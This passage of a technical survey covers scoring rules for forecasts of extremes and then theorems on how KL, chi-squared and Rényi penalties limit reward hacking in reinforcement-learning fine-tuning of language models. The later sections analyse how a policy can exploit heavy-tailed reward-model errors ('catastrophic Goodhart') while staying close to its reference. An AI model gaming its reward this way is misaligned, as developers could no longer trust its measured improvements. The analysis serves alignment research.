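for any distributions F₀ and F₁ and any λ strictly between 0 and 1. A mixture of two distributions then takes the larger of their two values, however small a share that distribution has in the mixture. The highest possible outcome is one example. If spring floods never exceed 5 metres and storm floods can reach 9, the maximum for all floods is 9 metres, even if only one flood in a million comes from a storm. Another example is the extreme value index. If the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), the index is 1/a, so a heavier tail has a higher index. In a mixture, the heavier tail eventually dominates. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that any number that ranks distributions by the heaviness of their tails is a max-functional.

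They prove by contradiction that these properties are not elicitable. Suppose F₀ has the value t₀ and F₁ has the larger value t₁, and suppose some penalty makes the true value the unique best report. Let D(λ) be the expected penalty for reporting t₀ minus the expected penalty for reporting t₁ when outcomes come from λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀. The expected penalty under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected penalties under its components, so D(λ) is linear in λ. It is negative at λ = 0, where t₀ is correct, and positive at λ = 1, where t₁ is correct, so at some λ in between it is zero and the two reports have the same expected penalty. But the true value for that mixture is t₁, which should have a strictly lower expected penalty than t₀, so no such penalty can exist.

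The argument doesn't apply to the mean, because the mean of a mixture lies between the means of its components and can be a better report than either of those. Asking for several numbers helped with the variance, but it doesn't help with max-functionals. Under mild conditions, no finite list of elicitable numbers determines a non-constant max-functional.

### Inventing a tail and missing one

Forecasters could instead report the whole distribution, from which anyone can calculate the tail property. Let G be the true distribution, H a distribution with a heavier tail, and M a forecast that mixes a share λ of H into G. As before, S(q, p) is the expected penalty on forecast q when outcomes come from p, and d(q, p) is the amount by which it exceeds the minimum, S(p, p). Because M is a mixture,

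S(M, M) = (1 − λ) · S(M, G) + λ · S(M, H).

Propriety means that S(M, M) is at most S(G, M) and that S(M, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting both and rearranging gives

d(M, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · d(G, H).

If d(G, H) is finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, but M has as heavy a tail as H for every λ above zero. The forecast can therefore be wrong about the tail by any amount and still score almost as well as the truth. Taillardat and colleagues had already proved a version of this for the weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb extended it to proper scores in general.

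Suppose, for example, that the true distribution is a standard normal, and a forecaster mixes in 0.1% of a power law whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x for x ≥ 1. The power law has an infinite mean, so the forecast does too. Yet the forecast's density is at least 0.999 times the true density at every point, so its log score is at most −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, worse than the true distribution's on any outcome. Forecasting a normal with its mean off by 0.045 standard deviations would worsen the expected log score by about 0.001 nats.

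The log score penalty is far larger when the heavy tail is real and the forecaster leaves it out. If outcomes come from the mixture and the forecast is the standard normal, the expected penalty is infinite. About one outcome in 100,000 exceeds 100. For an outcome of exactly 100, the penalty is about 5,000 nats under the normal forecast and 16 under a forecast that includes the tail. Until an outcome falls well outside the normal range, however, the forecast without the tail will usually score slightly better.

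This harshness depends on the normal distribution's very thin tail. If the forecaster includes a 0.1% power law whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ instead of 1/x, the expected log score is less than 0.001 nats worse than the best possible, even though the forecast has a finite mean and variance and the truth has neither. A missing tail reliably shows up in the log score only if the forecast's own tail falls off very fast.

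The CRPS gives the same expected penalty for forecasting a tail that doesn't exist as for missing one that does, because its divergence is symmetric. For the 1/x power law, either error adds about 0.0000015 to the expected CRPS, as much as misplacing the mean of the normal by 0.0023 standard deviations.

Whether such near-ties matter depends on the decision. The invented tail raises the level exceeded once in 1,000 outcomes only from 3.1 to 3.2, but it raises the once-in-a-million level from 4.8 to 1,000. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often care less about a max-functional than about a high quantile or expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a high quantile. Both are easier to score, because quantiles are elicitable and expected shortfall is elicitable together with the corresponding quantile.

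Scores can still rank many forecasts of extremes, because the theorem guarantees only that some forecasts with the wrong tail score nearly as well as the truth. If the true chance of a flood above 5 metres is 1%, a forecast of 0.9% has an expected log score only 0.00005 worse than the truth, while a forecast of 0.01% is 0.036 worse. If λ is small enough, no other method could determine from a finite record whether the extra tail is real, because a record drawn from M would probably contain no outcomes from H.

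### Many scores at once

A forecast that nearly ties with the truth under one score might do badly under another, so an evaluator could try using many scores together. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this creates a different problem. Suppose a class of proper scores is such that, when G is true, every forecast with a heavier tail does worse than G by at least a fixed ε > 0 under at least one score in the class. These forecasts include mixtures M with a tiny λ. By the inequality above, any score with d(M, G) ≥ ε has d(G, H) ≥ ε(1 − λ)/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. So for every H with a heavier tail than G, the class contains scores that give an arbitrarily large penalty for forecasting G when H is true.

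Allen and colleagues call such a class "all or nothing" and see no gain in using it to rank forecasts. If an evaluator judges each forecast by its worst result across the class, every forecast with too light a tail gets an infinite penalty, whether it is slightly or badly wrong.

But the theorem does not rule out every use of the class. The infinite penalty is a limit over many scores, and the penalty under each one can be finite. An evaluator could compare two forecasts score by score, and one could do better under every score even though both have an infinite worst case. For the CRPS and other scores with symmetric divergences, the infinite penalty applies to tails that are too heavy as well as to tails that are too light. For asymmetric scores, the theorem does not establish what happens when tails are too heavy. Allen and colleagues propose checking tail calibration separately from the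 score, by comparing the forecast and observed frequency and size of extremes above increasingly high thresholds.

### Two wrong forecasts

The ranking of two wrong forecasts depends on how fast the penalty rises on either side of the truth, and propriety does not determine that rate. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that many common scores penalize forecasts that are too wide differently from those that are too narrow.

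The theorems cover the log score, the CRPS, the quadratic score and the spherical score, among others. For a forecast with density f and an outcome y, the quadratic score is ∫f² − 2f(y), and its divergence is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. The spherical score is −f(y)/√(∫f²). The table applies the formulas to two forecasts with the right mean but the wrong standard deviation, when the true distribution is standard normal. Each number is the expected penalty minus its minimum.

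| Score | Standard deviation doubled | Standard deviation halved |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Quadratic | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Log | 0.318 | 0.807 |

Under the CRPS, quadratic and spherical scores, whether a forecast is penalized more for being too wide or too narrow by the same factor does not depend on the distribution's shape, as long as the forecast differs from the truth only in scale. For the CRPS, this follows because the divergence is symmetric and stretching both distributions by a factor σ multiplies it by σ. By symmetry, the penalty for doubling the spread equals the penalty for forecasting the original distribution when the truth is twice as wide. This is the halving error on a scale twice as large, so the penalty for doubling is twice the penalty for halving. The quadratic divergence is also symmetric, but stretching both distributions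 by σ divides it by σ, so the penalty for halving is twice the penalty for doubling.

Whether the log score penalizes overestimating or underestimating the scale more depends on the family of distributions. It penalizes overestimating less than underestimating by the same factor for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. The opposite holds for the inverse gamma distribution, and the two penalties are equal for the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. For a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is x^(−a), halving a makes the tail too heavy and gives a penalty of 0.19 nats, while doubling a makes it too light and gives a penalty of 0.31. Similarly, in rankings of Covid-19 and retail sales forecasters, wider forecasts tend to rank higher under the log score than under the CRPS.

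The choice of score also matters when averaging over tasks of different scales. Buchweitz and colleagues imagine two tasks that are identical except for scale, and two forecasters who are each better at one of them by the same relative margin. The forecasters tie under the log score. The forecaster who is better at the larger-scale task wins under the CRPS, and the other wins under the quadratic score. A forecaster can also improve their average CRPS by skipping the most variable tasks.

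These asymmetries may also give forecasters a reason to hedge when conditions might change. Suppose past outcomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the future mean is equally likely to be 2 or ½. Among exponential forecasts, the one with the best expected log score has a mean of 1.25. A forecaster who knows these odds would score better still by reporting their actual belief, an equal mixture of the two future distributions, so the example is consistent with propriety. The hedge helps only forecasters who have to stay within the exponential family or who don't know enough about the change to work out the mixture.

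*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares errors of equal size and opposite sign. If an event has true probability p and two forecasts give it p + γ and p − γ, the less certain forecast (the one with higher entropy) gets the better log score. The more certain forecast gets the better spherical score, and both get the same Brier score. Machete proves similar results for densities under some symmetry conditions, and finds that the CRPS does not distinguish errors that differ only in sign. This is compatible with the results of Buchweitz and colleagues, because doubling and halving the spread do not change the density by equal and opposite amounts.

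For a disaster with a true probability of 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% have errors of equal size. The Brier score's divergence is 0.000081 for both. The log score's divergence is 0.014 for the forecast of 0.1% and 0.0026 for the forecast of 1.9%, so it penalizes the underestimate about five times as heavily. The spherical score penalizes the underestimate about 4% less than the overestimate.

Machete suggests choosing a score according to which error does more harm. He recommends the spherical score for inflation forecasts because exaggerating the risk of extreme inflation could set off panic buying. His opposite example is drought, where underestimating the risk could lead to water shortages. But a 4% difference in penalty would do little to discourage exaggeration.

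### Scoring only the disasters

One way to focus on extremes is to evaluate forecasts only after an extreme event, as the public often does. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

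*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why scoring forecasts only when a disaster happens rewards alarmists. Under the log score, the penalty is then always −log q, where q is the forecast probability of disaster, so the best strategy is to set q = 1 every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that false alarms do the forecaster no harm because nobody evaluates them.

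The practice also misleads evaluators when no forecaster is trying to exploit it. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An "extremist" also knows it but adds 2.5 before reporting it. A third forecaster knows only the long-run average, which is zero, and always reports that.

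| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the largest error overall but the smallest error on the highest outcomes. High outcomes tend to be those where the noise was high. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The bias is worst when outcomes are mostly noise. Lerch and colleagues also illustrate the dilemma with probabilistic forecasts of US inflation and economic growth.

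Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this bias. If a forecaster is well calibrated, floods should follow 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance of flooding. An evaluator can check this for high-risk forecasts alone.

### Weighted and censored scores

Multiplying the log score by a weight of 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for all others brings the dilemma back, because ordinary outcomes again count for nothing. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids it by putting the weight on thresholds:

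∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

If the weight w(x) is 1 above 5 metres and 0 below, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the events "the height is at most x" at every x above 5 metres. These events are also scored on days when the height stays below 5 metres, so the score still penalizes false alarms and remains proper.

Conditional scores also focus on a region. They count only outcomes that fall there and score them using the forecast's distribution within the region, rescaled to sum to one. This does not reward alarmists, but it ignores the probability the forecast gives to the region itself. Two forecasts that give a 1% and a 50% chance of a flood above 5 metres get the same score if they agree on the relative probabilities of heights above 5 metres.

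*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) recommends censoring, which keeps that information. The evaluator merges all outcomes outside the region into a single outcome and then applies an ordinary score. With the log score, the penalty is −log f(y) if the outcome is inside the region, and otherwise −log of the total probability the forecast gave to outcomes outside it. If the original score is strictly proper, the censored score is strictly locally proper, meaning that a forecast has the best expected score if and only if it matches the truth everywhere in the region, whatever it predicts elsewhere. For a single tail, the censored CRPS is the same as the threshold-weighted CRPS.

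In an example from the paper, a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam has the better expected log score, with a forward KL of 0.12 against Jim's 0.32, largely because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim is right about his chance of winning, the only thing he cares about. Merging orange and blue into a single outcome reduces Jim's divergence to zero and Pam's to 0.07. A conditional score cannot distinguish their forecasts, because the region of interest contains only one outcome.

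Scoring the whole distribution may still be better than focusing on a region. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods on all the data. Lerch and colleagues use this to argue for the ordinary log score even when the user cares mainly about extremes. De Punder and colleagues prove that when the hypotheses specify the distribution only inside the region, the most powerful test compares censored likelihoods. The ordinary score therefore makes sense if accuracy on common outcomes is evidence of accuracy on rare ones, and the censored score if it is not. Neither result guarantees the most powerful test when both forecasts are wrong.

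De Punder and colleagues also tried the scores on stock returns, US inflation and Dutch temperatures. In each application they compared six forecasting methods and counted how many remained after statistical tests eliminated the rest. On average, conditional scores left 1.82 times as many methods as censored scores. This ratio overstates the advantage of censoring, because Holzmann and Klar had already proposed correcting conditional scores with a term for the probability of the region. With two versions of this correction, the ratio was 1.32 and 1.18, and in a few comparisons the corrected scores left slightly fewer methods than the censored ones. Eliminating more methods is useful only if the best ones survive, which is hard to check on real data.

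Weighted and censored scores are proper scores, so the limit that Brehmer and Strokorb found applies to them too. Merging outcomes never increases KL, so the invented 0.1% power law also worsens the expected censored log score by at most about 0.001 nats, wherever the region begins. Asymmetries also remain. With equal weights, the CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low equally, but not those that are too wide or too narrow. For positive outcomes, the weight 1/x equalizes the penalties for forecasts that are too wide or too narrow, but not for those that are too high or too low. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no weight function does both, except one that is zero everywhere.

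The evaluator also has to fix the region before seeing the outcomes and use the same region for every forecast. De Punder and colleagues give an example in which the region is instead the central range of each forecast's own distribution. The true distribution is a standard normal, and a rival forecast has half the true variance. If the region leaves out more than about 5% of each forecast's probability, the rival gets a better expected score than the true distribution.

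## Theorems on regularizing toward a reference

The choice of divergence and the tail of the reward determine whether penalizing departures from the reference policy can stop training from exploiting errors in the reward. Under the usual penalty, reverse KL, a policy can increase a heavy-tailed reward without limit while its divergence from the reference stays close to zero. Chi-squared and Rényi penalties limit the gain for many such rewards.

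### A large gain at almost no divergence

Suppose the reference policy gives answers with a reward above t with probability t⁻³, for any t of at least 1. The average reward is 1.5, and the probability of a reward above one million is 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy raises that probability to 10⁻⁵ and scales down all other answers very slightly. Answers above one million have an average reward of 1.5 million, so the policy's average reward rises by 10⁻⁵ × 1.5 million, or 15. Its reverse KL is

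10⁻⁵ · log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · log(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.00030 − 0.00001 = 0.00029 nats.

Chi-squared for the same policy is about (10⁻⁵)²/10⁻¹⁸, or 10⁸. The two values differ so much because the density ratio is 10¹³, while its logarithm is only about 30.

More extreme rewards give a larger gain at a smaller divergence. If the policy instead gives rewards above 10¹⁵ a probability of 10⁻¹², the average reward rises by 1,500 and the reverse KL is less than 10⁻¹⁰.

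Kwa and colleagues prove that the same is possible for every heavy-tailed reward. For any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has a mean above M and a reverse KL below ε. Their proof raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these answers has a reward above t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The reverse KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)).

With a heavy tail, P(r > t) falls more slowly than any exponential, so its negative logarithm grows more slowly than t and the divergence goes to zero. This holds for any c, however large, so the gain has no limit. With an exponential tail, the negative logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the divergence approaches a level proportional to c.

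The result for reward distributions also applies to language models, because if a policy reweights complete answers by their reward alone, its KL from the reference equals the KL between the policy's and the reference's reward distributions.

The effect on true quality depends on both parts of the proxy reward, U = V + X. If the error X is heavy-tailed and true quality V is light-tailed, some policies have an average U that goes to infinity as their KL goes to zero, while their average V approaches a value no higher than the reference's. In the example, only one answer in 100,000 changes, so if true quality always lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Catastrophic here means that training brings no benefit. The theorem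 does not establish whether the rare high-reward answers are harmful.

It also leaves open whether training would find such a policy. When the error is heavy-tailed, expected reward minus β · KL has no maximum, so the result depends on the path that training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, in which case true quality may grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed cap on KL, though their argument is informal. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward and how severely. Once exploitation provides most of the reward, the policy loses less reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers than by exploiting less often.

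A policy that learns only from its own samples may never encounter the extreme answers. In the example, only about one in 10¹⁸ answers from the reference would have a reward above a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post presenting the same results, originally said it was impossible to tell such a policy from the reference by observing its actions. The post changed "impossible" to "difficult" after a reader objected that training would have to come across the huge rewards, which would be easy to spot as outliers. The objection is strong for current methods if developers log the rewards, but weaker if a model can work out which answers would get extreme rewards without trying them first.

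### Light tails and independence

Light tails rule out this kind of failure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, a small enough KL keeps its average under the policy close to its average under the reference. They also prove the more optimistic result that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

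The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy shifts V exactly as it would if there were no error. Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance 4. The averages of V and X then rise by 1/β and 4/β. At β = 0.5, the KL is 10 nats, the proxy reward has risen by 10 and true quality has risen by 2. Four fifths of the rise in proxy reward is error, but true quality keeps rising as β falls.

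The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails. If V is exponential with mean 1 and X is exponential with mean 2, both are light-tailed, but the objective has no maximum once β falls to 2. When β is just above 2, the average of V has only doubled, from 1 to 2. The argument works if both tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why quality fell under heavy optimization in earlier experiments, even though the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also show that true quality can stay bounded under heavy optimization even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high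 proxy rewards then come almost entirely from answers in this middle band. Kwa and colleagues say that true quality approaches 0 as we select for ever higher proxy rewards, but the correct limit is 1, because answers at the top of the band need the least error to reach a given proxy reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study selection when quality and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. Among answers with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, average quality is approximately

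m · (Var V + Cov(V, X)) / Var U.

With the variances above and no correlation, this is m/5. They assume that V varies more than X, which guarantees a positive numerator. Without that assumption, a covariance of −1.5 would make the factor −¼, and quality would fall as the proxy rose. That proxy would be negatively correlated with quality from the start, so a developer could notice this before training. The problem in Kwa and colleagues' example is harder to notice because the proxy is positively correlated with quality under the reference.

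Heavy-tailed errors can make optimization harmful, not just useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, in which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which quality is exponential with mean 1 and large errors fall mostly on poor answers. If the error has a t⁻³ tail, answers with a proxy reward above 100 have an average quality of about one millionth, close to the minimum of zero. Selecting for such high proxy rewards replaces every answer with one from the extreme tail, whereas the low-KL policies change very few answers and so barely change average quality.

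Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting answers above a threshold also fails when the errors are independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises, so catastrophic Goodhart isn't specific to KL. If quality is heavy-tailed too, a low-KL policy could raise quality, error or both without limit, so we can predict almost nothing about the outcome from a small KL.

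### What each penalty guarantees

Whether a small divergence from the reference limits the gain in average reward depends on which divergence is used and how the reward is distributed under the reference. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference.

**Reverse KL** needs exponential moments. Take the distribution proportional to π_ref · exp(λr) for some λ > 0. The KL from the policy to this distribution can't be negative, and writing it out gives

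λ · gain ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ(r − μ))].

For a normal reward, the last term is λ²σ²/2, and choosing the best λ bounds the gain by σ√(2 · KL). When the KL is 10 nats, the gain is at most 4.5 standard deviations. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for any sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose tails are no heavier than a normal's. Mroueh notes that earlier experiments had found the same square-root growth, and that no better training algorithm could exceed the bound. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the exponential moment is infinite for every λ > 0, so the inequality does not limit the gain.

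Bounding the gain with chi-squared requires only that the reward have finite variance under the reference. If w = π/π_ref is the density ratio, the gain is E_ref[(w − 1)(r − μ)], which is at most σ√χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the t⁻³ example, σ is 0.87, so a policy with a chi-squared of 0.0003 can gain at most 0.015, whereas the policy with a reverse KL of 0.0003 gained 15.

The guarantee fails if the reward has infinite variance under the reference policy. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5) under that policy. The average reward is still finite, but a policy can raise it by 300 with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 by increasing the probability of a reward above 10¹² from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰.

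**Rényi divergence of order α**, for α > 1, requires the reward to have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), by Hölder's inequality. If the reward has tail t^(−a) with a > 1, α must therefore exceed a/(a − 1), which is 1.5 for a t⁻³ tail and 3 for a t^(−1.5) tail. As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence approaches KL and the order of the required moment grows without bound, but no power law has finite moments of every order.

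For the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a finite mean reward under the reference is enough to bound the policy's average reward. A divergence of at most k limits every density ratio to e^k, so the policy's average reward is at most the average over the best e^(−k) share of the reference's answers. With k = 1 and the t⁻³ tail, the policy's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 0.6.

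**Wasserstein distance** gives a useful bound only when the reward changes slowly with distance. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gain in expected reward is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. If distance is the number of changed words and changing one word can add 1,000 points, a budget of 0.1 allows a gain of 100 points.

**Forward KL, Hellinger and total variation** limit the gain in reward only if the reward is bounded. If rewards span a range R, the gain is at most R times total variation, which the other two divergences limit. Without a bound, the gain can be large even when the reward is normally distributed under the reference. For example, a policy could match the reference 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer whose reward is more than a million standard deviations above average. It would gain at least 1,000 standard deviations with a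 forward KL of 0.001, but its reverse KL would be about 500 million nats.

| Divergence from the reference | What the reward needs | Largest gain in average reward | Value in the t⁻³ example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Finite exponential moments | σ√(2 · KL) for normal tails | 0.0003 |
| Chi-squared, policy over reference | Finite variance | σ√χ² | 10⁸ |
| Rényi of order α, policy over reference | Finite moment of order s = α/(α − 1) | e^(D/s) · (E_ref\|r − μ\|^s)^(1/s), where D is the divergence | 18 at α = 2 |
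| Rényi of order ∞, policy over reference | Finite mean | Average of the best e^(−D) share of answers, minus μ | 30 |
| Wasserstein | At most L of change per unit of distance | L · Wasserstein | Depends on the distance |
| Forward KL | Range R | R√(KL/2) | 0.00001 |
| Squared Hellinger | Range R | R√(2 · squared Hellinger) | 0.000005 |
| Total variation | Range R | R · total variation | 0.00001 |

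These bounds limit how much any quantity can rise, including the error. If the proxy reward has risen by more than the error possibly could have, true quality must have improved. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this idea to prove a guarantee for chi-squared that doesn't need independence. Suppose the proxy and true quality have a correlation ρ > 0 under the reference, and measure both in standard deviations. The proxy then equals ρ times quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has variance 1 − ρ². Applying the chi-squared bound to the remainder gives

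gain in quality ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

For example, with a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the remainder can account for at most 0.22 standard deviations of the proxy's gain. If the proxy has gained 0.4 standard deviations, quality has gained at least 0.2.

Developers can measure the proxy's gain directly, but the correlation is harder to establish. If one answer in a trillion has an error of 10 million, it adds 100 to the variance of the error. No realistic sample would contain that answer, so the measured correlation could be far too high. So even a guarantee that requires only finite variance depends on rare errors that nobody has seen.

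For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only the choice of action in each situation isn't enough, because a small change in one choice can lead to very different situations later. They prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only action choices can give a similar guarantee. The two comparisons are the same for a model that gives a single answer to a prompt.

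### The optimal policies

The form of the optimal policy shows how each penalty treats an extreme reward. Suppose training maximizes expected reward minus β · E_ref[f(w)], where w is the ratio of policy to reference. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase this objective, so r(y) − β · f′(w(y)) must equal a constant λ for every answer to which the policy gives positive probability. Solving for w gives the optimal policy.

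| Penalty | f(w) | Optimal ratio w | Optimal policy's reward tail if the reference's is t⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | w log w | Proportional to exp(r/β) | No optimum exists |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 if that is negative | Like t⁻² |
| Rényi of order α | w^α, up to a rescaling | Proportional to (r − c)^(1/(α − 1)) above a cutoff c, and 0 below | Like t^(−3 + 1/(α − 1)), if α > 1.5 |
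| Forward KL | −log w | β/(λ − r) | No optimum exists |

Reverse KL reweights answers exponentially in their reward, and no power-law tail falls fast enough to offset that growth. Under chi-squared, the weight grows only in proportion to the reward. Under forward KL, λ must be at least as large as every reward, which is impossible if rewards have no upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues derive the Rényi formula for a policy with a fixed divergence budget. Extreme rewards have less influence in this formula because a power grows more slowly than an exponential. They credit the cutoff for this, but the cutoff removes answers with low rewards. Chi-squared and Rényi penalties, unlike reverse KL, can remove such answers entirely, which is a drawback if the developer wants to preserve rare skills.

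The rewards of real models are bounded, but this doesn't make reverse KL safe if the bound is high. Suppose ordinary answers have rewards between −10 and 10, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one flawed answer has a reward of one million and a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Under a reverse KL penalty, the flawed answer becomes more likely than all others combined once β falls below about 24,000. At higher values of β, the average reward of ordinary answers rises by less than 0.0001 over the reference, so no value of β gives a useful improvement without making the flawed answer dominant.

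With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the flawed answer one time in a trillion, and the average reward of its other answers rises by 0.8. A real training run might never sample an answer this rare, in which case the optimum under reverse KL would poorly predict the result.

Clipping all rewards at 10 would also solve the problem here. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards where they fit the task, but warn that clipping can introduce errors. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

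A guarantee also applies only if training uses the penalty the developer thinks it does. Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that this can fail in GRPO, a popular method for training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates the penalty on each sampled token by v − 1 − log v, where v is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals reverse KL. But training differentiates the estimate with the samples held fixed, which on average gives the gradient of forward KL. A developer could therefore report reverse KL while training against forward KL, which guarantees nothing unless the reward is bounded. Zhang and Ba show that multiplying the estimate by a correction factor gives the right gradient.

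### Guarantees for chi-squared and Rényi training

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies a chi-squared penalty to training on a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, using a formula that contains log w. The paper's method, chi-squared preference optimization, clips extreme values and replaces log w with w + log w, which corresponds to a penalty combining chi-squared and reverse KL. The chi-squared part limits large ratios, and the KL part keeps probabilities above zero.

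If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal ratio under the combined penalty is at most about 1 + R/β, whereas under reverse KL alone it can reach about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The chi-squared penalty suits this setting because a reward model fitted to the reference's answers is reliable mainly on similar answers. If its root-mean-square error on the reference's answers is ε, its average error on another policy's answers is at most ε√(1 + χ²), again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Keeping chi-squared small therefore limits the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers.

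The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

B · e^(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference, N is the number of candidate policies, and B bounds the range of rewards that those policies imply. The shortfall is therefore small if the reference often gives the kinds of answers that π* does. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the candidate policy that the data cover worst.

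Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example, here with 1,000 comparisons. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer with a reward of ½. It also gives each of two long shots with a probability of 1 in 2,000. One long shot has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as do all remaining answers. There is a 14% chance that neither long shot appears in the data, in which case the data don't show which one is better. If training then favors the bad one, at β = 0.032 the DPO policy gives it 99.99% of the time, while the policy from chi-squared preference optimization gives it 0.8% of the time.

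A larger β would largely fix DPO's problem in this case. At β = 0.145, the DPO policy gives the bad long shot only 3% of the time. But Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to argue that DPO can do badly at every β.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the candidate policies include the optimal one under the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R) is 7 when R = 1 but 485 million when R = 10, so the guarantee is almost useless for rewards with a wide range. Huang and colleagues say that this factor comes from the standard model of how people choose between answers and appears in all earlier results of this kind. The theorem addresses errors caused by too little data, but doesn't cover heavy-tailed rewards or systematic mistakes by the people who compare the answers.

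Zhang and colleagues do cover some heavy-tailed rewards. They assume that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. For a policy with a Rényi divergence D of order α > 1, they prove that

gain ≤ K · (2^(1/θ) · (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends on α and θ, and K is a norm of the reward that measures its scale. Reverse KL gives no such limit when θ is below 1.

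These tails are lighter than any power law, so the theorem doesn't apply to the t⁻³ example, although the simpler chi-squared bound does. The theorem is also uninformative for small budgets, because its bound doesn't go to zero with the divergence. For θ = ½ and α = 2, the bound is at least 8.9K at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero. The theorem is more useful for large budgets, because its bound grows only like D^(1/θ), where D is the order-2 divergence, while the chi-squared bound grows like e^(D/2).

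Like the other bounds on average reward, this bound limits how high the proxy can go. To conclude that true quality improved, a developer would still have to bound the error similarly and show that the proxy gained more than the error.

### Best-of-n

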